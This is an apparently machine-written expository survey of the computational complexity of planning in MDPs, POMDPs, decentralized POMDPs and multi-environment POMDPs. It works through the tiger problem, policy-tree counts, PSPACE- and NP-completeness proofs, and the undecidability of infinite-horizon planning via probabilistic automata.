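# The complexity of optimal policies in partially observable and decentralized decision processes

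## Decision processes, policies and complexity classes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. At each step the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The agent then receives a reward, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy specifies the agent's action in every situation it might meet, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward.

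In an MDP, the agent always sees the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations that depend on the state, such as a noisy sensor reading. A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several agents that share one reward, and each agent acts on its own observations. Researchers use POMDPs to model robot navigation, factory control and oil exploration, and Dec-POMDPs to model robot soccer teams and the control of power grids.

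The computation needed to find an optimal policy depends heavily on the model. Efficient algorithms for MDPs have existed for decades. Over a short horizon, finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete for a POMDP and NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP. With no time limit, the POMDP problem is undecidable.

### The three models

A POMDP has a finite set S of states with a known starting distribution, a finite set A of actions and a finite set Ω of observations. A table P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a table O gives the probability O(a, s′, o) of observing o when action a has led to s′. A reward function R assigns a number to each transition. The horizon T is the number of steps over which rewards count.

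Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, treat the MDP as a POMDP in which every observation reveals the state. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent has its own sets of actions and observations, while the transitions and the single shared reward depend on all the agents' actions. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) works through a standard small example, the tiger problem, in detail. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. Listening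 leaves the tiger where it is and produces one of two sounds, "tiger left" or "tiger right", which is correct 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues.

This tiger problem is a POMDP. If the doors were glass, it would be an MDP, because the agent would see the tiger. Adding a second agent in front of the wooden doors makes it a Dec-POMDP. Each agent hears its own sound, with its own 15% chance of error, and does not hear the other's. The pair receives one reward that depends on both actions, such as a large penalty if they open different doors.

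### The belief state

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep track of how likely each state is. This probability distribution is the belief state, b. Suppose the agent takes action a and then observes o. By Bayes' rule, its new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(a, s′, o) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum is the probability the agent assigns to having reached s′ before it takes the observation into account. The factor in front weights this probability by how likely the observation is in s′, and the denominator rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1.

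In the tiger problem listening does not move the tiger, so the sum is just the old belief. Starting from 0.5, a single "tiger left" raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second "tiger left" raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), which is about 0.97. If the second sound is "tiger right", the two sounds cancel and the belief returns to 0.5.

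These numbers determine when opening a door is worthwhile. At belief 0.85, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the reward of −1 for listening. At 0.97, the expected reward of opening it is about +6.7. With one step left, opening and listening have equal expected reward at a belief of exactly 0.9. Listening does not change the world, and its only benefit is that it allows a better choice later. POMDPs use the same calculation of expected reward for actions that gather information and actions that use it.

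For a single agent, the belief state is a sufficient statistic. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same optimal future behaviour, so the agent can discard the history and keep the belief. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this depends on no other agent conditioning its actions on anything, and that it fails with two agents. In the two-agent tiger problem, for example, suppose each agent has listened twice and one of them has heard "tiger left" both times. It is 97% sure where the tiger is, but the chance that its partner also heard "tiger left" twice is only about 70%. If the agents are penalized for opening different doors, the agent needs to know what its partner will do, and it can't get that from a distribution over the tiger's position alone.

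### Policies as trees

The agent chooses its first action before observing anything, and each later action can depend on everything it has observed so far. A deterministic policy is therefore a map from observation histories to actions. It can be drawn as a tree, which Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy tree. The root holds the first action and has one branch for each possible observation, and the node at the end of each branch holds the next action.

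A randomized policy cannot have a higher expected reward than the best deterministic policy, because its expected reward is an average over deterministic policies. The same holds for a team with a shared reward, so it is enough to count deterministic policies.

Let there be a actions, o observations (at least two) and horizon T. The tree has one node at the top, o nodes on the next level, o² on the level after that, and so on down to o^(T−1). In total a policy fixes

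1 + o + o² + … + o^(T−1) = (o^T − 1)/(o − 1)

choices, and since each choice has a options, the number of policies is a raised to that power. The tiger problem has 3 actions and 2 observations. With T = 4 a policy fixes 15 choices, and there are 3^15 = 14,348,907 policies. A joint policy for two such agents is a pair of trees, so the count squares, to about 2 × 10^14.

| Horizon | Choices per policy | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
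|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10^14 | about 4 × 10^29 |

The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because it is exponential in the number of choices, which grows exponentially with the horizon. At T = 10, a single agent has about 10^488 policies.

Garrido-Merchán counts policies differently, indexing them by the agent's past actions as well as its observations. With two actions, two observations and three steps, this gives 2^21 policies, about two million, whereas indexing by observations alone gives 2^7 = 128. The larger figure counts policies as distinct even if they differ only in what to do after actions they never take. Since a deterministic policy already fixes the agent's past actions, observation histories are enough to define it.

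For the tiger problem with T = 4, one can find the best of the 14,348,907 policies by hand. The agent listens three times, then opens the opposite door if all three sounds agree and listens once more otherwise. The expected reward is about 2.42. Such simple optimal policies are typical of small problems, where most policy trees are not optimal from any starting belief. With T = 2, Kaelbling and colleagues find that only five of the 27 trees are ever optimal, though a planner still has to work out which five.

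### Threshold problems, reductions and completeness

Complexity theory classifies problems with yes-or-no answers, so the search for an optimal policy has to be restated as one. In the usual version, called the threshold problem, the input includes a number K and the question is whether some policy has an expected reward of at least K. For the tiger problem with T = 4, the answer is yes for K = 2 and no for K = 3. Anyone who can compute the optimal value can solve the threshold problem by comparing that value with K, so optimization is hard if the threshold problem is.

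One can prove that K = 2 is attainable by showing a policy and computing its value, but proving that K = 3 is unattainable requires ruling out every policy.

Difficulty here means how fast the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the size of the input. For a decision process, the input is the written-out model, including all its probability tables. Bernstein and colleagues also require the horizon to be smaller than the number of states, which prevents a short input from specifying an extremely long process. (The tiger problem with T = 4 meets this condition if we add three unreachable states.) Restricting the horizon makes the hardness results stronger, because they hold even for short horizons.

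Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that turns every instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, which translates x into f(x) and solves that instead, so B is at least as hard as A. To prove that planning is hard, one therefore encodes a problem already known to be hard as a planning problem, not the reverse.

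A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it. A completeness result therefore gives both a lower bound on the problem's difficulty, from hardness, and an upper bound, from membership.

### The classes, and which of them differ

Five complexity classes matter for decision processes. In the definitions below, n is the input size, "polynomial" means at most n^k for some constant k, and "exponential" means at most 2^(n^k).

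- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. It is the usual stand-in for "efficiently solvable".
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a proof of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the standard example: given a logical formula, is there an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it true? The assignment is the proof.
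- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP: yes-answers have a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

Each class contains the one before it. A problem in P is in NP because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly. NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, and it must halt before repeating one or it will loop forever. EXP lies inside NEXP for the same reason that P lies inside NP.

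Proving that the classes differ is much harder. The time hierarchy theorem establishes that machines with exponential time can solve problems that no polynomial-time machine can, so P differs from EXP and therefore from the larger class NEXP. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that a NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Since P and EXP differ, at least one of the inclusions of P in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP must be strict, but the theorem does not show which. The claim that a PSPACE-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm therefore rests on the conjecture that P and PSPACE differ, which nearly all theorists believe.

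Lists of open problems in this field age quickly, because AI systems settled many of them in 2026. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which conjectures that satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Here n is the number of variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) sets out the consequences. The new algorithm beats 2^(cn) for every c > 0, though only slightly, and it falls far short of subexponential algorithms for all of NP. It also gives a faster way to simulate proof-checking machines on ordinary ones. Simulating a machine that runs for time t takes time 2^O(t(log log t)³/√(log t)), compared with 2^O(t) for the obvious method. For NEXP the gain is small. With t = 2^n, the exponent is 2^n · (log n)³/√n up to a constant factor, so the running time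 is still doubly exponential, whereas EXP allows only a single exponential.

In late November OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, concerning how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged the result the most important of the year in the field but saw no technique in it for separating the traditional classes. The theorist Scott Aaronson was more hopeful, writing on November 25 in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof that P ≠ NP "is not far". Three days later Basu and Sabin, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), still described the question as unsettled.

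If P equalled NP, then EXP would equal NEXP. The proof pads each input with enough blank symbols that exponential time in the original length is polynomial in the padded length. A proof that EXP and NEXP differ would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, and no such proof was public on November 28, 2026. Garrido-Merchán's monograph, dated November 10, likewise leaves open the possibility that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP coincide. Planning for a team is therefore only conjectured to be harder than planning for a single agent who sees only part of the state, though the conjecture is well supported.

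### The baseline: planning when the agent sees the state

For an MDP, dynamic programming finds an optimal policy by working backwards from the last step. Let V_t(s) be the best expected reward obtainable from state s with t steps to go, and set V_0(s) = 0. Then

V_t(s) = maxₐ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + V_(t−1)(s′)].

Filling in the table for all states and steps takes about T · |A| · |S|² multiplications, which is polynomial in the size of the input. The maximizing actions form an optimal policy.

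A fully observable problem also has exponentially many policies, |A|^(|S|·T) if each policy picks one action for every state and step. Dynamic programming avoids enumerating them because the best action in one state does not constrain the choice in any other, so a large number of policies does not by itself make planning hard. When the state is hidden, the choices are no longer independent, because the agent must take the same action in all the states that its history leaves possible. Hiding the state can also greatly reduce the reward. In the tiger problem, the best expected total reward over four steps is 40 (10 per step) with glass doors, which let the agent see the tiger, and 2.42 with wooden doors.

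Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that MDP planning is complete for P. Completeness for P is defined using reductions limited to logarithmic memory, because a polynomial-time reduction could solve the problem itself. The result covers finite horizons, infinite horizons with discounted rewards, and infinite horizons with average rewards. It implies that planning is efficient on one processor but probably cannot be sped up dramatically by using many, since every problem in P could then be sped up the same way. Fast parallel algorithms do exist when the transitions are deterministic.

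The finite-horizon result holds only if the horizon T is short relative to the input. If T is written in binary, a few dozen digits can specify trillions of steps, and computing an optimal policy becomes EXP-complete even though the agent observes the full state.

With a short horizon, the complexity depends on what the agent can observe. An agent that observes nothing chooses only a list of T actions. This list is short enough to serve as a proof that the threshold is attainable, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this case is NP-complete. With informative but imperfect observations, the list becomes a tree of exponential size, which is too large to serve as such a proof, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

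## Why planning for one agent with partial observation is PSPACE-complete

Writing down an optimal policy for a POMDP can take exponential memory, because the policy tree has a separate branch for every observation history. Computing its reward takes only polynomial memory, because an algorithm can work through the branches one at a time and erase each one before starting the next. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this for short horizons in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, and also proved the matching lower bound, PSPACE-hardness.

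### Searching the tree without storing the policy

The possible runs of a process form a tree, where each path is a sequence of states, actions and observations. The agent cannot distinguish two paths with the same observation history, so a search for the best policy must assign them the same action. The easiest way to guarantee this is to search over observation histories and keep, for each one, a weight for every state the process might be in.

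Let w(s) be the probability, given the agent's past actions, that the process has produced the observations so far and is now in state s. When the agent takes action a and observes o, the weights become

w_ao(s′) = O(a, s′, o) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) w(s).

This is the belief update without the final division. Let r(w, a) be the expected immediate reward of action a under these weights. The best reward obtainable with t steps to go is then V_0(w) = 0 and

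V_t(w) = maxₐ [ r(w, a) + Σₒ V_(t−1)(w_ao) ].

The algorithm evaluates this formula depth-first. It tries an action, takes the first possible observation, computes the new weights and repeats the procedure from there. When it returns, it adds the result to a running total, erases everything below that point and moves on to the next observation. After covering all the observations for an action, it keeps the total if that total is better than the best one so far.

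The memory holds at most T levels at any moment, each with one list of weights, one action, one observation and two totals. The numbers also stay short, because if every input probability is a multiple of 1/D, every weight after t steps is a multiple of 1/D^(2t+1), and its length grows only in proportion to t.

In the tiger problem with T = 10, three actions and two observations give six continuations at each step, so the walk visits 1 + 6 + 6² + … + 6⁹ = 12,093,235 histories. It can skip nearly all of the roughly 10^488 policies because the agent's choice after one history does not affect what it can earn after another, so the algorithm can take each maximum separately. The same independence between states makes MDPs easy, but a POMDP can have exponentially many histories, so the walk still takes exponential time.

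### Turning a quantified formula into a POMDP

The hardness proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas. Such a formula has a quantifier, either "there is" or "for all", in front of each variable, as in "for all x there is y such that x or y is true". We can read it as a game in which two players set the variables in the order of the quantifiers. One player sets the "there is" variables, and an opponent sets the "for all" variables. The formula is true if the "there is" player can always make the part after the quantifiers true.

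Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. A machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but a short formula can describe the whole run. The machine gets from configuration c to configuration d in 2^k steps if there is a midpoint e such that it gets from c to e in 2^(k−1) steps and from e to d in 2^(k−1) steps. One "for all" quantifier covers both halves, so the formula needs only k rounds of quantifiers to describe 2^k steps.

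The reduction starts from a formula with n variables and m clauses. Each clause joins some variables or their negations with "or", and an assignment has to satisfy all the clauses. The corresponding POMDP has horizon n.

1. At the start, a random draw selects one of the m clauses, each with probability 1/m. The agent does not see which.
2. At step j, the j-th variable receives its value. For a "there is" variable, the agent's action is the value. For a "for all" variable, a fair coin determines the value and the action has no effect. The agent observes the value in both cases.
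3. A flag, which the agent cannot see, switches on as soon as some value satisfies the selected clause, and then stays on.
4. After the last variable, the reward is 0 if the flag is on and −1 if it is off.

The question is whether some policy has an expected reward of at least K = 0. Since no reward is positive, such a policy must end with the flag on in every outcome. The agent does not know the clause, so its choices must satisfy all the clauses, whatever the coins show. The policies that do this are exactly the winning strategies in the game.

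The random draw also keeps the POMDP small. A process that tracked all m clauses together would need a flag for each, and the flags would have 2^m settings. With the draw, a state records only the selected clause, the position j, the latest value and one flag, so there are at most m(4n + 1) states. The state doesn't need to include earlier values, because the flag records everything about them that affects the reward. The agent still has to remember them, since it may need any of them to choose well later.

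In the formula "for all x there is y: (x or y) and (not x or not y)", the two clauses require x and y to differ. The formula is true because the agent sees x and then picks the opposite value for y. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is y such that for all x", which is false because the agent must choose y before the coin determines x. The table compares the two games, and each row has probability 1/4.

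| Selected clause | x | Agent sees x, then sets y to its opposite | Agent sets y = 1 before x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | 0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| x or y | 1 | satisfied | satisfied |
| not x or not y | 0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| not x or not y | 1 | satisfied | not satisfied |

The expected reward is 0 in the first game and −1/4 in the second. Choosing y = 0 in the second game does no better, since it fails in the first row instead. The proof depends on hiding the selected clause from the agent. An agent that could see the clause would choose y = 1 for "x or y" and y = 0 for "not x or not y", and would earn 0 although the formula is false.

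When the formula is false, every policy has an expected loss of at least 2^(−n)/m. A deterministic policy is a strategy for the "there is" player, and because the formula is false, some setting of the "for all" variables leaves at least one clause unsatisfied under that strategy. The coins produce this setting with probability at least 2^(−n), and the draw independently selects the unsatisfied clause with probability 1/m. In the example, the actual loss is 1/4, which exceeds the bound of 1/8 because only one of the two variables depends on a coin.

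With 20 "for all" variables and 100 clauses, this loss may be only about one in a hundred million. The reduction therefore proves that perfect play is hard to find, but leaves open whether nearly perfect play is easy to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) settled this question using formulas derived from interactive proofs.

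The complexity also depends on the reward threshold. Suppose the rewards were 1 for a satisfied clause and 0 otherwise, and the question were whether some policy has an expected reward above 0. A policy would then need only a nonzero chance of reaching a satisfied clause. Lusena and colleagues report that this version is complete for NL, a class inside P. Adding a constant to all the final rewards changes neither the optimal policy nor the difficulty of finding it, so a "policy existence" result is informative only if its threshold is stated.

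### Why precomputation does not remove the difficulty

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, in general, even years of computation before deployment would probably not let an agent choose optimal actions quickly afterwards.

Suppose that every POMDP had a polynomial-length string, however long it took to compute, that let a controller choose each action of an optimal policy in polynomial time. The formula from the reduction would then be true exactly when some string makes the controller end with the flag on for all coin flips and all selected clauses. If the formula is true, the precomputed string does this, because an optimal policy never loses. If the formula is false, no string does, because every policy loses in some outcome.

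The test has the form "there is a short string such that, for all short strings, a fast check succeeds". Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP, the first level, uses only "there is", and each further level adds one switch between the two quantifiers. Quantified formulas allow any number of switches. If the fast controller existed, one switch would be enough for all of them, and PSPACE would equal the second level, which few theorists expect.

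This corollary is stronger than the statement that good policies are hard to find. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) points out that a policy can be hard to find and still have a compact representation. For example, a satisfying assignment for a large formula may take a very long time to find but needs only one bit per variable. The corollary makes it unlikely that good POMDP policies always have a compact representation that a fast controller can use.

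A slow controller can still act optimally with little memory. It stores the observations it has received and, before each action, spends exponential time rerunning the depth-first walk from its current belief state. The corollary also applies only to exactly optimal play.

### How much the agent has to observe

An agent that observes nothing can compute its list of T actions in advance, store it, and execute it with no further computation. Finding the list is still NP-complete. To check a proposed list, an algorithm starts with the initial state distribution, updates it at each step using the transition tables, and adds up the expected rewards. This takes about T · |S|² multiplications.

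The hardness proof uses the same construction without the "for all" variables. A random draw selects a clause, and the agent's list of actions assigns a value to each variable in turn. Because the agent learns nothing about the clause, it makes the same assignment whichever clause is drawn. The expected reward is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −1/m if it is not. The bound has no factor of 2^(−n) because the construction uses no coins.

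If the agent in the first game had to choose y without observing x, its best expected reward would fall from 0 to −1/4, the same as with the quantifiers swapped. "For all x there is y" differs from "there is y such that for all x" only in whether the choice of y may depend on x, and in a POMDP, observations allow that dependence.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate cases in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. Planning is NP-complete when each observation either reveals the state completely or carries no information. Between two revelations the agent follows a fixed list of actions, so a policy needs only one action for each combination of the last revealed state, the time of that revelation and the current time. A table of these actions is short enough to serve as a proof, with at most about |S| · T² entries.

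Planning becomes PSPACE-hard again when the agent gets partial information between revelations. Bovy and colleagues prove this even for an agent that sees the true state with probability 1/2 at every step and gets an ordinary observation otherwise. With some small probability the agent never sees the state, and in those outcomes it has to play the quantified-formula game as before. To have an expected reward of exactly 0, a policy must not lose even then. The hardness again comes from outcomes with exponentially small probability, so an agent that often sees the state may lose very little reward by planning badly for those outcomes.

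PSPACE-hardness also depends on randomness in the transitions or observations. If both are deterministic, only the starting state is uncertain. A policy then leads to at most one history per starting state, so at most |S| branches of its tree can be reached, and planning is NP-complete.

### Long horizons and compact models

The depth-first walk needs one level of memory per step, so it stays within polynomial memory only if the horizon is polynomial in the size of the input. Requiring a horizon shorter than the number of states ensures this, though Lusena and colleagues note that any other polynomial limit would give the same complexity. The hardness proof already uses a horizon shorter than the number of states, with n steps and up to m(4n + 1) states.

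Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, proved that MDP planning is EXP-complete when the horizon is written in binary, which settled a question open since 1987. The upper bound follows from dynamic programming, which takes exponentially many rounds. Each round uses only one value per state from the round before, but storing these values can take exponential memory because they can become exponentially long, for instance if a value halves at every step. The hardness proof uses this length to store the tape of an exponential-time machine in the digits of large numbers. It then reproduces the machine's steps by repeatedly applying a function built from addition and maximum, as dynamic programming does.

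Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, knew of no exact classification for POMDPs with the horizon written in binary. The problem is EXP-hard because MDPs are a special case. It lies in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, because the depth-first walk still works with exponentially many levels.

Compact descriptions have a similar effect. A system with k yes-or-no features has 2^k states, but its description can be short if the next value of each feature depends on only a few others. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) maps how the complexity changes with the description, the observations and the type of policy. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) summarizes the results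 for compact models with long horizons, but its summary sentence attaches EXP and NEXP to the wrong cases. The table gives them in the right order.

| Input | Agent sees the state | Agent observes nothing | Agent observes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tables, short horizon | P-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact description, long horizon | EXP-complete | NEXP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

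Each class in the lower row is the exponential counterpart of the one above it. The problems in the lower row provably have no polynomial-time algorithms.

According to *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, planning with a compact description and a short horizon is PSPACE-complete even when the agent sees the state. It remains PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden. The list of weights would now be exponentially long, but the walk doesn't need to store it. For each history, it can go through the possible state sequences one at a time and add up their probabilities.

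### One policy for several possible models

So far the agent has known all the probabilities in its model. In a multi-environment POMDP, it knows only that one of several models is correct. For example, a robot might have one of several motor faults, or experts might disagree about how a system behaves. The models share their states, actions and observations. An adversary chooses one model before the start and cannot change it later. The value of a policy is its expected reward in the worst model.

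Randomized policies can now beat every deterministic one. Suppose that guessing "left" earns 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and guessing "right" does the reverse. Either guess alone guarantees only 0, while choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. The earlier argument for deterministic policies no longer applies because it relied on the value of a randomized policy being an average of the values of deterministic ones, and the minimum over several models is not such an average.

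Brice and colleagues proved that the problem remains PSPACE-complete for a short horizon. The lower bound carries over from ordinary POMDPs, which have a single model. For the upper bound, they record a policy's performance as a list of N expected rewards, one for each of the N models. Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets then implies that a mixture of at most N deterministic policies is enough.

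The walk can no longer take a maximum at each history, because one continuation may earn more in the first model and another more in the second, and which is preferable depends on the rewards after other histories. The algorithm therefore guesses an action at each history, computes the finished branch's expected reward in each of the N models, and erases the branch. After doing this for N policies, it checks whether some mixture of them reaches the threshold in every model. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can do the same using at most the square of the memory.

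A more practical version of the algorithm uses exponential memory in the worst case and discards any policy that another policy beats in every model. On a test problem with 574 states, 35 models and five steps, it took 13 minutes, while the earlier solver did not finish within an hour. The longest horizon it handled in any test was seven steps.

The general problem thus gets no harder in this classification, but some easier special cases do. Bovy and colleagues worked out which.

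| What the agent observes | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| Partial information | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Partial information, with no randomness in transitions or observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The state | P-complete | PSPACE-complete, even if the models differ only in how they label the states |
| The state or nothing, with a probability that depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete, even if the models differ only in these probabilities |
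| The state or nothing, with the same positive probability in every state | NP-complete | NP-complete if the models differ only in this probability |

The argument that the two cases stay in NP regardless of how the models differ replaces the adversary's choice of model with a random draw. By the minimax theorem, the best guaranteed reward equals the best reward against the least favourable draw. A random draw over models is an ordinary POMDP, with the model as part of the hidden state. If the agent observes nothing in any of the models, it observes nothing in the combined POMDP either, so its best response is a list of actions. N such lists form a short proof, and a linear program finds the probabilities for mixing them. The same argument works for models without randomness, because only the starting state of the combined POMDP is random.

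The argument fails for MDPs because the agent can't observe which model is correct, so the combined process is no longer an MDP. A clause can be hidden even when its states have their own labels. In the quantified-formula game, each clause's states get their own set of labels, and the models differ by rotating these sets among the clauses. An agent that sees a label from the first set can't tell which clause it is in, since every clause produces that set in one of the models. To guarantee a reward of 0 in the worst model, its responses to those labels have to satisfy all the clauses.

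Revelation probabilities that differ between states can also encode a formula. The proof has one model for each clause and makes the agent guess a coin flip after every variable. In each model, the agent is likely to see the coin if the latest value satisfied the clause. This encoding is impossible if each model has a single revelation probability for all its states, because more frequent revelation never hurts the agent. The worst model is then the one with the lowest probability, and the planner can ignore the others.

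## Why infinite-horizon planning is undecidable

The depth-first walk over observation histories ends because the process stops after T steps. If rewards count forever, the tree of histories is infinite, and an algorithm needs another way to establish that no policy reaches the threshold. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left the difficulty of this case open in 1987. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every POMDP, however much time and memory it uses. An algorithm may still solve many particular POMDPs. The problem is undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing, although over a short horizon that agent's problem is only NP-complete.

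### A finite automaton that flips coins

The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves randomly between finitely many states, some of which count as accepting. Each letter σ has a table M_σ with the probability of moving from any state to any other. Let π be the row of starting probabilities, and let f be a column with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The automaton then accepts the word σ₁σ₂…σₘ with probability

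π · M_σ₁ · M_σ₂ · … · M_σₘ · f.

The emptiness problem asks whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold, such as 1/2. The word may have any length.

This is already a planning problem. The letters are the actions, and the accepting states are the goal. The agent receives the same observation after every step, so its policy is a fixed sequence of actions, which is a word. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) treats these automata as "blind" POMDPs.

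A probabilistic automaton with only three states (undecided, accepted and rejected) can record a word of any length in its acceptance probability, as long as the word ends in 1. While undecided, it flips a fair coin at each letter. On heads it stays undecided, and on tails it accepts if the letter is 1 and rejects if the letter is 0. It therefore accepts the word 101 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary. Similarly, a belief state in a POMDP is a list of only |S| numbers, but their digits can hold an unlimited amount of information.

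### Checking a computation with coins

A 1989 proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton shows how an automaton can use coin flips to check a computation. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives the proof in full. The computation runs on a counter machine, a finite program with two counters that it can raise or lower by 1 and test for zero. Such machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide whether a given machine ever halts when both counters start at 0.

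The agent's word should record a halting run. For each step, it gives the first counter as a block of zeros, the second as a block of ones, and then the program's current state. With finite memory, the automaton can check the format, the beginning, the end and the order of the program states. It can't directly check that each counter was updated correctly from the previous step, because the counters may grow beyond any number it can store.

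Suppose two blocks, of lengths i and j, should be equally long. The automaton tracks the remainder of i − j on division by 12 and answers "different" if it is not 0. Otherwise the answer depends on four fair coins:

- The automaton flips a red coin twice for every symbol in the first block.
- It flips an orange coin twice for every symbol in the second block.
- It flips a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in either block.

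A coin is lucky if it lands heads every time. The answer is "different" if the red or orange coin is lucky and neither the blue nor the green coin is. It is "same" if the blue or green coin is lucky and neither the red nor the orange coin is. Otherwise there is no answer.

If i = j, the automaton flips every coin 2i times, so the answers "same" and "different" are equally likely. If the lengths are 10 and 22, it flips the red coin 20 times and the blue and green coins 32 times each. "Different" is then at least 2^(−20) / (2 · 2^(−32)) = 2,048 times as likely as "same". This bound holds for any unequal lengths that pass the remainder test, because they differ by at least 12. With a small adjustment, the same method checks whether two lengths differ by exactly 1.

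The automaton makes one such comparison for each counter at each step of the record. It marks the record correct if every comparison returns "same" and incorrect if every comparison returns "different". Any other combination is void. If the record is true, the two marks are equally likely. If it is false, at least one comparison is 2,048 times as likely to return "different" as "same", and none is more likely to return "same", so the automaton is at least 2,048 times as likely to mark the record incorrect as correct.

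Almost every result is void, so the agent has to repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" result and rejects after ten "incorrect" results. If the machine halts, the agent can repeat the true record until the acceptance probability exceeds 0.99, since the chance of ten "incorrect" results before the first "correct" is 1/1,024. If the machine never halts, every record is false, and the automaton rejects every word with probability at least 0.99. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would therefore solve the halting problem for counter machines, which is undecidable.

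The words in this proof are extremely long. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions, or about 8 × 10^60 for ten steps.

Another proof, which Fijalkow gives in a short form, uses binary fractions like the 5/8 above. It starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem asks whether, given a list of pairs of strings, some sequence of pairs spells the same string on both sides. With the pairs (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), taking the first, third, second and third pairs spells 101110011 on both sides. Let x and y be the binary fractions for the two strings that a sequence spells. An automaton can accept the sequence with probability A = x/2 + (1 − y)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when the strings match. A second automaton, which runs two copies of the first and accepts if one particular copy accepts and the other rejects, has acceptance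 probability A(1 − A). This reaches 1/4 only when A = 1/2, so Post's problem becomes the question of whether any word is accepted with probability at least 1/4.

Rote refines this approach to construct a fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 letters, where only the starting distribution varies. No algorithm can decide, given that distribution, whether some word has an acceptance probability above 1/4. Restricting planning to small models therefore does not make the problem decidable.

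### From words to rewards

Madani and colleagues extended the undecidability result to all the usual ways of scoring an infinite process. The table shows one encoding of the coin-flipping automaton for each. The automaton never leaves its accepting state, so that state can serve as the goal.

| Criterion | Reward in the encoding | Is some policy above the threshold? | Can an algorithm approximate the best value? |
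|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching a goal | None needed | Undecidable | No |
| Undiscounted total reward | 1 on first entering the goal | Undecidable | No |
| Long-run average reward | 1 for every step in the goal | Undecidable | No |
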